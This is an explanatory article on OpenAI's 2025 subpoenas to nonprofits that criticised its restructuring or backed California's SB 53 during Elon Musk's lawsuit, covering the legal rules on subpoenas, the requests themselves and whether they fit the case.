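# OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to critics of its restructuring

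## The Musk lawsuit, the restructuring and the power to subpoena outsiders

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, and some of their staff personally, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. The subpoenas were legal demands for documents, which a lawyer in a US federal case can issue without a judge's prior approval. The recipients, who included critics of OpenAI's plan to change its corporate form and supporters of a California AI safety bill, called the demands intimidation. OpenAI said it was asking who funded and coordinated its critics, and called such requests routine in litigation.

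### Musk v. Altman

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would build advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft put $13 billion into it over the next four years. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, started a rival company, xAI, in 2023 and sued in 2024. The case, Musk v. Altman (No. 4:24-cv-04722), went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

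The lawsuit's central claim came from charity law. Musk said he had donated on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would stay a nonprofit, and that Altman and Brockman broke both and profited from doing so. Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence unclear but refused to dismiss the claim before trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI replied that the money came without conditions, that Musk had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary, and that he was suing to damage a competitor. It had already made that last argument in counterclaims, its own legal claims against Musk in the same lawsuit, which the judge allowed to proceed in August 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

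Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that he dropped the fraud claims on the eve of the jury trial, leaving only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, restore OpenAI's nonprofit status, and order the payment of as much as $134 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm (Michigan Public put the sum at up to $150 billion).

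None of that was decided. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he filed, and so had sued too late. The verdict did not bind Gonzalez Rogers, but she agreed with it and dismissed the case, including the claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI. One of Musk's lawyers immediately said he would appeal. The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. It also has little bearing on the subpoenas, because courts judge a subpoena by the dispute as it stood when the lawyers sent it, and in 2025 the dispute was wider than the two claims that reached the jury.

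### The restructuring

During the lawsuit, OpenAI was trying to do what Musk objected to. Its first plan, which became public in 2024, would have turned the enterprise into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. The nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

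A charity has no shareholders to object when its directors give away too much, and American law assigns much of that oversight to state attorneys general. OpenAI had to satisfy two of them. It is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. Her office describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, and his authority extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

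Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024. The Markup (2025) reported that by January 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was asking OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. Outsiders pressed both offices. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, after what Jennings called "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, OpenAI had changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation.

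The two offices then spent months on the revised plan, so throughout the summer of 2025 the restructuring depended on officials whom critics could still hope to persuade. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their memorandum on 27 October. Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by what is now the OpenAI Foundation.

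The conditions were substantial on paper. The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model. California also obtained regular meetings with representatives of both boards and 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission. Critics were unconvinced. The foundation would hold only about 26 percent of the company, and experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw numerous ways for the for-profit side to end up in charge. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed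 its values on the business.

### Encode, the Midas Project and SB 53

Encode, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, is an advocacy organisation that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager in 2020 to bring young people into AI policy. Nathan Calvin is its general counsel. In December 2024, Encode filed an amicus ("friend of the court") brief in Musk's case, supporting his request that the court stop the conversion while the case went on. Such a brief lets a non-party (a person or organisation that is neither suing nor being sued) offer arguments on a question before the judge. Encode also backed "Not For Private Gain", an April 2025 open letter in which former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others urged the two attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control.

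Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a much smaller watchdog, to hold AI companies to their public commitments. In June 2025 it and the Tech Oversight Project published the "OpenAI Files", an online collection of documents and reporting on OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture. That August it organised an open letter, at openai-transparency.org, which called on OpenAI to disclose how the restructuring would affect its legal duties to the public. Unlike Encode, it had filed nothing in Musk's lawsuit.

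Both groups also supported SB 53, a California bill on the most powerful AI systems. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Encode as one of three sponsoring organisations and the Midas Project among several dozen supporters. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed the bill.

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. It places the most extensive duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the analysis defines as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of such models, by default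 every three months. Developers must report serious safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law bars them from silencing or punishing covered employees who report dangers to the authorities. Violations of the publication and reporting duties carry penalties of up to $1 million each. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

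The new bill passed the state Senate 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025, when it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In June an expert group Newsom had convened after the veto recommended more transparency from AI developers, and in July the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the disclosure rules, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. More amendments followed on 5 September. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the amended text 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, to take effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the first legislation of its kind in the nation.

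### How a lawyer can demand a stranger's documents

American civil cases have a long stage called discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other and from non-parties. Two of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern OpenAI's subpoenas. Rule 26 limits what anyone may request, and Rule 45 covers the subpoena itself. *Rule 45. Subpoena*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, contains the text of Rule 45 and notes from the committee that drafted it, which explain unusually openly how the subpoena power works.

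A lawyer for one side issues a subpoena by filling in a form and signing it. The form carries the name of the court where the case is pending, but no judge reads it. Judges once ordered each subpoena, and later clerks handed out blank ones on request. Since 1991 lawyers have been able to issue subpoenas themselves. The lawyer attaches a numbered list of requests for production, each describing a set of documents to hand over. The lawyer must send the other parties a copy of the subpoena before serving it on the recipient, so Musk's side was entitled to see each of OpenAI's subpoenas in advance.

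Someone must then serve the subpoena, which means delivering a copy to the person it names. Anyone aged 18 or over who is not a party to the case may do this, anywhere in the United States. The subpoena has the same legal force whether a professional process server or a law enforcement officer delivers it.

The requests have to stay within the scope of discovery. A party may seek unprivileged material if it is relevant to a claim or defense that either side has raised and the request is proportionate to the case, under the version of Rule 26 in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, which took effect in 2015. Proportionality depends on factors such as the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. The same limits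 apply to requests made to non-parties.

The relevance test is broad. It covers counterclaims as well as the original complaint, and it can cover material useful only for discrediting a likely witness. Before 2015, a judge could also, for good cause, allow discovery of anything relevant to the general subject of a lawsuit, but an amendment that year removed that option. A document about OpenAI's restructuring therefore had to bear on something that one side in Musk's case was trying to prove or disprove, not just share the case's general subject.

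Non-parties get some further protection. The lawyer who sends a subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing "undue burden or expense" on the recipient. A court must penalise a lawyer or party who fails to do so, and the penalty may include lost earnings and legal fees. According to the committee notes, abuse of a subpoena can also be grounds for a separate lawsuit. The notes to Rule 26 warn against using discovery "to wage a war of attrition" or to coerce a party, whether rich or poor.

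The recipient of a subpoena can send a written objection to the opposing lawyer who issued it. The deadline is 14 days after service or the date set for compliance, whichever is earlier. A group served on 1 September and given a month to produce its files would have until 15 September to object. The objection can cover some or all of the requests and does not need a judge's permission. Once it arrives, the recipient can lawfully withhold the disputed material unless a court orders otherwise. To get the material, the lawyer must persuade a judge that the subpoena was proper.

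The party that issued the subpoena can enforce it by filing a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order the recipient to hand over documents they have refused to produce. The motion goes first to the court for the district where the documents are due. The place where they are due must be within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business in person. That court can transfer the dispute to the judge in the main case if the recipient agrees or in exceptional circumstances. Any order to produce must protect a non-party from significant expense. The recipient can also ask a court to quash the subpoena, and the court must quash or modify one that demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden.

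If nobody files a motion, the recipient keeps the documents and no judge rules on whether the requests were reasonable. The demand does not formally lapse, because the rule allows a motion to compel "at any time", which in practice means until the court's discovery deadlines have passed. A recipient can wait months without knowing whether the other side will ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

A court may hold in contempt a recipient who ignores the subpoena without adequate excuse instead of objecting, although according to the committee notes this would be rare without an earlier order to comply. A recipient who misses the deadline may also lose the right to object. Objecting takes some skill. Under the notes to Rule 26, a "boilerplate objection" on proportionality is not enough. Anyone withholding documents as privileged must say so and describe them well enough for the other side to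 assess the claim, without revealing the privileged content. For an advocacy group, the privilege most likely to matter is associational privilege, the First Amendment's protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal communications. Its limits are set by case law that few laypeople know. An organisation, unlike an individual, must have a lawyer to appear in federal court.

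The expense therefore falls more heavily on the recipients. A large company's lawyers can send largely the same list of requests to many nonprofits, while each recipient has to read it, preserve its files and answer within two weeks. The protection against significant expense applies to the cost of complying with a court order, and a group that objects and never hears back has no such order. To recover its legal fees, the group would have to go to court itself and show that the subpoena was an undue burden.

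## Who was subpoenaed, what was demanded and how they answered

### The recipients

Most public information about the recipients comes from the recipients themselves. Seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI by 20 October 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). Other recipients may not have disclosed theirs.

| Nonprofit | Date of service (2025) | Individual recipient | Amicus brief in Musk's case |
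|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Early August | Nathan Calvin, general counsel | Yes |
| The Midas Project | 19 August | Tyler Johnston, founder | No |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2 October | Max Tegmark, president (in August) | None reported |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | By September | Jeffrey Gardner, chair | None reported |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Not public | None reported | No |
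| Ekō | Not public | None reported | No |
| San Francisco Foundation | Not public | None reported | None reported |

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) gives the date for Encode and reports that OpenAI served Calvin with two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him. Gardner's name comes from Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which also lists Encode's founder as a recipient. Neither Calvin nor Field mentions a subpoena to the founder, so her inclusion may be a mistake.

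Encode was the exception in having filed an amicus brief in the case. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had not filed one. Like Encode, they had publicly criticized the restructuring. LASST had backed the "Not For Private Gain" letter, and Ekō had run a campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Page was not a neutral observer, since he had worked on that letter with several of the recipients. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his comments, Calvin's thread, Kwon's replies and the text of the requests to Encode.

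The San Francisco Foundation, a charitable funder, was also subpoenaed. It had been asking California's attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets and had questioned how much equity the nonprofit would receive. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met with OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

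### How the subpoenas arrived

Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner on a Tuesday evening when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door and handed him the subpoena. Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and told him to have a good night.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote on 10 October that he had checked with the company's outside law firm. He said the firm had used its standard vendor and that it is quite common for deputies to work part-time as process servers. He added that the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, "so it should not have been a surprise."

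Calvin does not seem to have answered this point. According to thezvi, he responded to Kwon by quoting other people's criticisms, and those quoted in the post are about the breadth of the requests, not the phone call. In Field's article ten days later, Calvin still described the visit as a surprise. Kwon was repeating what others had told him. It remains unclear whether anyone called and what they said.

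OpenAI sent Johnston two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for the Midas Project, where he was the only employee. At 7:07 p.m. on 19 August, while he was travelling in California, his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was knocking on their door with legal documents. The man worked for Smoking Gun Investigations, LLC, a local firm that OpenAI had hired. Johnston eventually received the papers by email.

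### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon published the nine requests for production, inviting people to "judge for themselves what this was really focused on." Several refer to "You or ENCODE", which suggests the text comes from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally.

Five of the nine concern links to Musk:

- No. 1 covers any part that Musk, his companies or his associates played in forming Encode.
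- No. 2 covers their involvement in Encode's advocacy, lobbying, public statements or policy positions on OpenAI or the lawsuit.
- No. 3 covers communications with them about OpenAI or the lawsuit, along with any document that refers to those communications.
- No. 4 covers donations, loans or investments from Musk or his companies, including ones that they only contemplated.
- No. 8 covers any role they had in the open letter at openai-transparency.org.

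If Krietzberg's date for service is right, OpenAI's lawyers wrote No. 8 within days of the letter's publication.

Nos. 2 and 3 name Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and FLI separately from Musk, so a document could qualify without any connection to him. If Calvin had emailed someone at FLI to discuss OpenAI's restructuring plan, No. 3 would have covered the email and any later document that mentioned it. Two nonprofits that work on the same issue are likely to have many such exchanges.

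Request No. 9 covers a letter of intent to buy OpenAI dated 10 February 2025, from the time of Musk's $97.4 billion offer, and any other "actual, potential, or contemplated bid" for all or part of OpenAI or its assets. Encode, a three-person policy group, was unlikely to hold confidential takeover papers, but the request, read literally, would also cover an internal message in which its staff discussed news of the offer. By 29 August a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery on that offer and on Meta's involvement for the time being, as Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

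The other three requests have no limit to Musk at all, and most of the later argument is about them.

In request No. 5, OpenAI asked only for "documents sufficient to show" all of Encode's funding sources. A single spreadsheet might have satisfied the request, but it would have had to name every donor, including those with no tie to Musk, Meta or any AI company, and give the amount and date of each contribution.

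No. 6 covers all documents and communications about "the governance or organizational structure of OpenAI" and any change to it. OpenAI already had its own governance records. It stood to gain Encode's records of the campaign: drafts of public letters, notes on strategy, any correspondence with officials reviewing the restructuring, and messages to and from allies.

In request No. 7, OpenAI asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI." The request mentions coordination with Musk only as an example, after the word "including", so it also covers documents that have nothing to do with him.

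This was a great deal of material for Encode, which had sponsored SB 53 and also helped draft it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin wrote that the demand covered his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. For example, an email from a legislator's aide asking whether a change to the incident-reporting deadline would lose the bill any support would fall under No. 7, even if it mentioned neither Musk nor OpenAI. If a former OpenAI employee had texted Calvin to explain, from experience, why staff at AI companies needed the bill's whistleblower protections, he would have had to give OpenAI that text with the sender's name on it.

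Calvin's deadline for objecting fell in August, while the legislature was still considering the bill.

Kwon defended the wording in a second post. He wrote that asking for "all" documents is standard language, which the lawyers on each side then narrow through negotiation and objections, and that critics who focused on one word were ignoring hundreds of others that showed what OpenAI was after. Lawyers do often open with a broad request and settle for less. But No. 7 would have been broad even without the word "all", because it asked for documents about SB 53 whether or not Musk had any connection with them.

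### What OpenAI asked of the others

Kwon also published the subpoena to Johnston and correctly pointed out that it does not mention SB 53, although the Midas Project had supported the bill too. Most of its requests resemble those sent to Calvin. They cover links to Musk and Meta, all of the Midas Project's funding sources, and all documents on OpenAI's governance or structure and any potential change to them. Instead of the request about SB 53, it has one for documents about potential investment in OpenAI by for-profit entities.

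Leaving out SB 53 did little to reduce the demand. The Midas Project's two large projects that summer, the OpenAI Files and the open letter, were both about OpenAI's governance, so the request for documents on governance covered most of the work behind them. Field reported that the source material for the OpenAI Files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company. The open letter gathered more than 10,000 signatures, and the correspondence about it contained private information about people who had signed. Johnston wrote that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. The wording is his, but it is a fair reading of a demand for every communication on the subject.

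Less is public about the other subpoenas. Page wrote that OpenAI had asked all four subpoenaed groups he knew of, including Ekō and LASST, for all their documents on its governance. Bell said OpenAI had asked the San Francisco Foundation a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and had also demanded everything connected to OpenAI's structure and governance. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said only that FLI's subpoena was "quite broad", like those to Encode and others.

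OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for all documents and communications on two California bills: SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. OpenAI's lawyers therefore asked at least two of the seven groups, Encode and LASST, about their work on legislation, and the requests covered three bills.

### How the recipients answered

Encode refused to provide its private communications. Calvin wrote that Encode had sent OpenAI an objection explaining why, and that OpenAI never replied. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that Encode had said it would hand over no documents because Musk does not fund it.

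Kwon's account is broadly similar. He wrote that OpenAI's lawyers had dealt with Calvin's, that the exchanges were civil and professional, and that Calvin's lawyers "denied they had materials in some cases and refused to respond in other cases." Presumably the denials concerned Musk and Meta, since Calvin has said that no such documents exist, and the refusals concerned the rest. Calvin complained that nobody replied to the objection, but the lawyers could still have had civil conversations at some other point.

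OpenAI does not appear to have filed a motion to compel against Encode. Kwon complained that most of the company's questions were still unanswered, but he did not mention asking a judge to order answers, and he ended with "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." None of the other recipients who spoke to Field mentioned such a motion. If OpenAI filed none, no judge had to decide whether it was entitled to Encode's messages about SB 53 or to the Midas Project's sources.

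Johnston found a lawyer and compared notes with other recipients. He learned that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. By 20 October he had avoided handing over all the documents, though it is unclear from Field's wording whether he handed over any. He answered the question about Musk publicly. Futurism quoted him as saying that the Midas Project had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and that OpenAI could have found this out by asking. He also pointed Field to the group's public tax filing, which showed that it had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year.

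The formal responses of the other five groups are not public. OpenAI served FLI on 2 October. Eight days later, before the usual time for objecting had run out, Kwon announced that discovery had closed.

### How the story came out

The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September, and its version was much milder than the one that followed. Its reporter, Emily Shugerman, described the subpoena to Calvin as a request for documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and for communications with Musk and Zuckerberg. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the paper that the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. CANI appeared in the same report. Readers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was asking about little besides rival billionaires. thezvi,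 who had already criticised the subpoenas, later wrote that he had thought they demanded nothing more.

Calvin knew otherwise, but he held back the full story while the bill was pending. He told Goldman he did not want SB 53 to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. Around the time Newsom signed the bill, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" it. Calvin gave this as another reason for speaking out.

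Calvin posted his thread on X on Friday 10 October, about two months after the deputy's visit. He described the visit and the demand for his communications about SB 53, and accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston followed with his own account. Kwon replied the same day and attached the nine requests, apparently expecting them to help OpenAI's case. Request No. 7 was as Calvin had described it, and critics soon quoted it back to Kwon. In a second post, Kwon included the subpoena to Johnston, which showed that OpenAI had sent similarly broad demands to a group with no part in the lawsuit.

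Other recipients came forward over the next ten days, including FLI and the San Francisco Foundation, which both confirmed to Field that they had been subpoenaed. OpenAI did not give her a comment before her article was published.

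## Whether the demands fitted the lawsuit

Rule 26 let OpenAI ask for material relevant to any claim or defense in Musk's case. OpenAI's best argument for relevance comes from its own counterclaims.

### The counterclaims

In counterclaims filed on 9 April 2025 against Musk and xAI, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a years-long campaign to damage a company he had failed to control. It said that in March 2023, days after quietly incorporating xAI, he backed a six-month moratorium on developing AI more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4, and that his lawyer then demanded OpenAI's confidential records. In 2024 Musk sued in state court, withdrew the case the day before a hearing, and sued again in federal court two months later. OpenAI also said he attacked the company in posts to more than 200 million followers on X, and wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware urging them to force an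 auction of the nonprofit's assets.

On 10 February 2025 Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for those assets, on behalf of xAI and a group of investors, some of them unnamed. OpenAI called the bid a sham. The letter contained no evidence of financing, and one investor, Ron Baron, said he had committed only $5 million. OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke, a reference to a character called 974 Praf in a science fiction novel. Under the restructuring, the nonprofit would exchange its interest in the business for shares in the new corporation, so someone might have to value that interest. Even if the bid was a sham, a public offer of nearly $100 billion could push that valuation up and unsettle investors.

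OpenAI made two legal claims, unfair competition under California law and interference with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. Both are based on Musk's bid. The rest of the alleged campaign serves mainly as evidence that he would do something similar again unless a court stopped him.

Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims, arguing that they targeted activity the First Amendment protects, including his warnings to the two attorneys general, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 12 August, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025) reported. She found that the publicity around the bid was too far removed from courtroom advocacy for the litigation privilege, which shields statements connected with a lawsuit, to cover it, according to Mealey's *Musk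 Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). OpenAI could now try to prove its allegations, but it had not yet proved any of them.

### What a link to Musk could have proved

OpenAI could have defended the subpoenas by pointing to its counterclaims, though Kwon's public defence did not mention them. OpenAI had accused Musk of "pretending to represent the public" while serving xAI, and of provoking regulators. If he had secretly paid for a nonprofit's petition to California's attorney general, that would have been another, better hidden episode in the alleged campaign. It could have helped OpenAI show his motive, claim punitive damages for malice, and persuade the judge that only an injunction would stop him.

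OpenAI also had reason to think that Musk recruited others. Rogelberg's *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reports that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing the bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter. This is probably why OpenAI asked small nonprofits about Meta. OpenAI told the court that Meta's communications would "shed light on the motivations for the bid" (quoted in StratNews Global, *Musk discussed OpenAI deal with Zuckerberg, Meta declined*).

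Page, the former litigator who criticised the subpoenas, thought the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, provided its requests were well-founded and narrowly tailored. He also wrote that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits to attack OpenAI would be relevant. That seems too strong, given what OpenAI had alleged. Grimmelmann also said the supposed links were speculative, and that objection is harder to answer.

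The counterclaims do not name any of the seven nonprofits. Timing partly explains this, since OpenAI filed the counterclaims on the day of the coalition's petition to Bonta and months before the Midas Project's summer campaigns. But Encode had filed its amicus brief more than three months earlier, and OpenAI did not include it in a long, detailed list of Musk's methods.

The requests about Musk himself fit the counterclaims reasonably well. thezvi harshly criticized the subpoenas as a whole but did not fault OpenAI for asking Encode about donations from Musk. OpenAI could have asked Musk for the same information, since he was a party to the case. But a company that suspects its opponent of hiding something has a reason to check his answers against someone else's, and a group that has never taken his money can say so quickly.

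The same reasoning does not apply to the requests for all of Encode's funders and all its documents on OpenAI's governance or SB 53. OpenAI's counterclaims do not mention SB 53 or any other bill. A donor with no tie to Musk is not evidence that Musk harassed anyone. Request No. 4 already covered money Musk gave "directly or indirectly", which weakens any argument that OpenAI needed the full list of donors in case he had used an intermediary.

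OpenAI's defences to Musk's own claims might have given it another reason for the demands. It had pleaded 55 defences, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Strike*, which removed some of them. Kwon did not rely on any of the 55 either.

### Kwon's arguments

Kwon argued that Encode had inserted itself into active litigation and was therefore "subject to standard legal processes". He also found it suspicious that a safety organisation would side with Musk.

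Page replied that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit and had offered an opinion on only one question, whether stopping the restructuring would be in the public interest. He wrote that nonprofits do this all the time and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief, and Page said drily that he expected she would be subpoenaed too.

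Page was right that Encode did not take on a party's obligations by filing a brief. That alone does not make the subpoena improper, because Rule 45 allows subpoenas to people with no connection to a case. OpenAI still needed to show that the documents were relevant, and by August the brief was a poor reason to think they were. Encode had written it to support Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which Gonzalez Rogers had denied on 4 March, so who paid for the brief could no longer affect that decision.

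Kwon also complained that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Page answered that the brief included funding information. They may have been referring to different funding, since the usual statement in an amicus brief covers who paid for the brief, not everyone who supports the organisation. If Encode's statement did the same, OpenAI already knew who had paid for the brief, and Kwon was still correct that Encode had not disclosed all its funding. But he needed a reason connected to the case for demanding the rest.

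O'Leary, the lawyer for OpenAI, gave a broader reason. She wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", The Decoder reported. OpenAI's counterclaims were against Musk and xAI, so a donor's shares in some other AI company would have proved nothing against either, though voters and officials might well want to know about them.

Kwon's second post addressed the groups that had filed nothing in court. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations "ran campaigns backing his opposition to OpenAI's restructure", which raised questions about funding and coordination. The campaigns did follow the lawsuit, but that is weak evidence of either, because OpenAI's plan became public in 2024 and its critics would have appeared at about that time whether or not Musk was paying them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, wrote that most people working on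 AI safety were sceptical of the change. Encode, LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had also all publicly criticised Musk, according to Page. None of this rules out secret funding, but it leaves OpenAI with little evidence beyond the fact that Musk and the nonprofits agreed about the restructuring.

Kwon described the Midas Project as one of several "suddenly newly formed" groups. It was young and small, but the tax filing that Johnston mentioned to Field showed income for the previous year, so the group was already operating before the campaigns of summer 2025.

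The dispute with Meta gives some support to his defence that "all documents" is an opening position that lawyers then narrow. OpenAI had asked Meta for its communications about the restructuring, and had narrowed that request by the time the two companies argued about it in court. Meta called the request irrelevant "even as narrowed", according to StratNews Global. OpenAI seems not to have offered to narrow its request to Encode, if Calvin is right that nobody replied to Encode's objection. The duty to avoid undue burden also applies before any recipient objects.

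Kwon suggested that groups without relevant information "can simply respond that way". That answer works for the requests about Musk, and Calvin has said publicly that Encode has no such documents. But Encode sponsored SB 53, so it could not truthfully give the same answer to request No. 7, which sought documents about the bill.

### The Future of Life Institute and CANI

OpenAI had a better reason to ask about FLI. Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. He also signed the March 2023 open letter, organised by FLI, that called for the six-month moratorium. OpenAI listed Musk's support for that moratorium among the acts of harassment it alleged, although it did not mention FLI. Questions about Musk's payments to FLI or his part in the letter would therefore have clearly related to the counterclaims.

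Musk's old donation to FLI does not show that he was behind its work in 2025. He made it in the same year that he helped to found OpenAI, eight years before the alleged campaign began. The donation also gives little support to the requests for Encode's and others' communications with FLI. Discussing a policy that both groups oppose is ordinary advocacy, so those messages would be evidence against Musk only if FLI had been acting for him, and OpenAI had not shown that it was.

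OpenAI suspected that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) was connected to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, partly because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. "Elon doesn't know anything about it," they said, according to The Decoder, which also reported that the groups OpenAI targeted denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

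The couple's explanation shows that the names were a coincidence, but not who funded CANI. O'Leary complained that the groups kept avoiding that question. OpenAI could reasonably have asked CANI whether any of its money came from Musk, but the similarity in names was a poor reason to ask for much more.

### Donor lists and private messages

Associational privilege was another obstacle, because it protects some documents even when they are relevant. The privilege comes from the First Amendment, which restrains the government rather than private companies like OpenAI. It can still apply to a private company's subpoena because enforcing the subpoena ultimately depends on a court, which is part of the government.

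The privilege goes back to NAACP v. Alabama (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and a state court ordered the group to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members. It refused, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the penalty. Members whose names had come out had lost jobs and faced threats, and the justices concluded that disclosure would probably drive people away.

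Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021) concerned donors. California made charities give the state attorney general the names of their largest contributors, in confidence, to help it detect fraud. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. California was collecting names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely using them, and the majority held that a demand of this kind must be narrowly tailored to its purpose. (The attorney general on the losing side was Rob Bonta, who later reviewed OpenAI's restructuring.)

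Unlike those two cases, Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010) involved one private litigant seeking documents from another. Two same-sex couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, demanded internal messages from the campaign that had promoted it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required the campaign to show that disclosure was likely to deter people from taking part, for instance by exposing them to harassment. The campaign did so, and the couples then had to show that the messages were highly relevant (a stricter standard than Rule 26's), that they had tailored the request carefully, and that they could not get the information elsewhere. They failed to do so, and the campaign did not have to hand over the messages.

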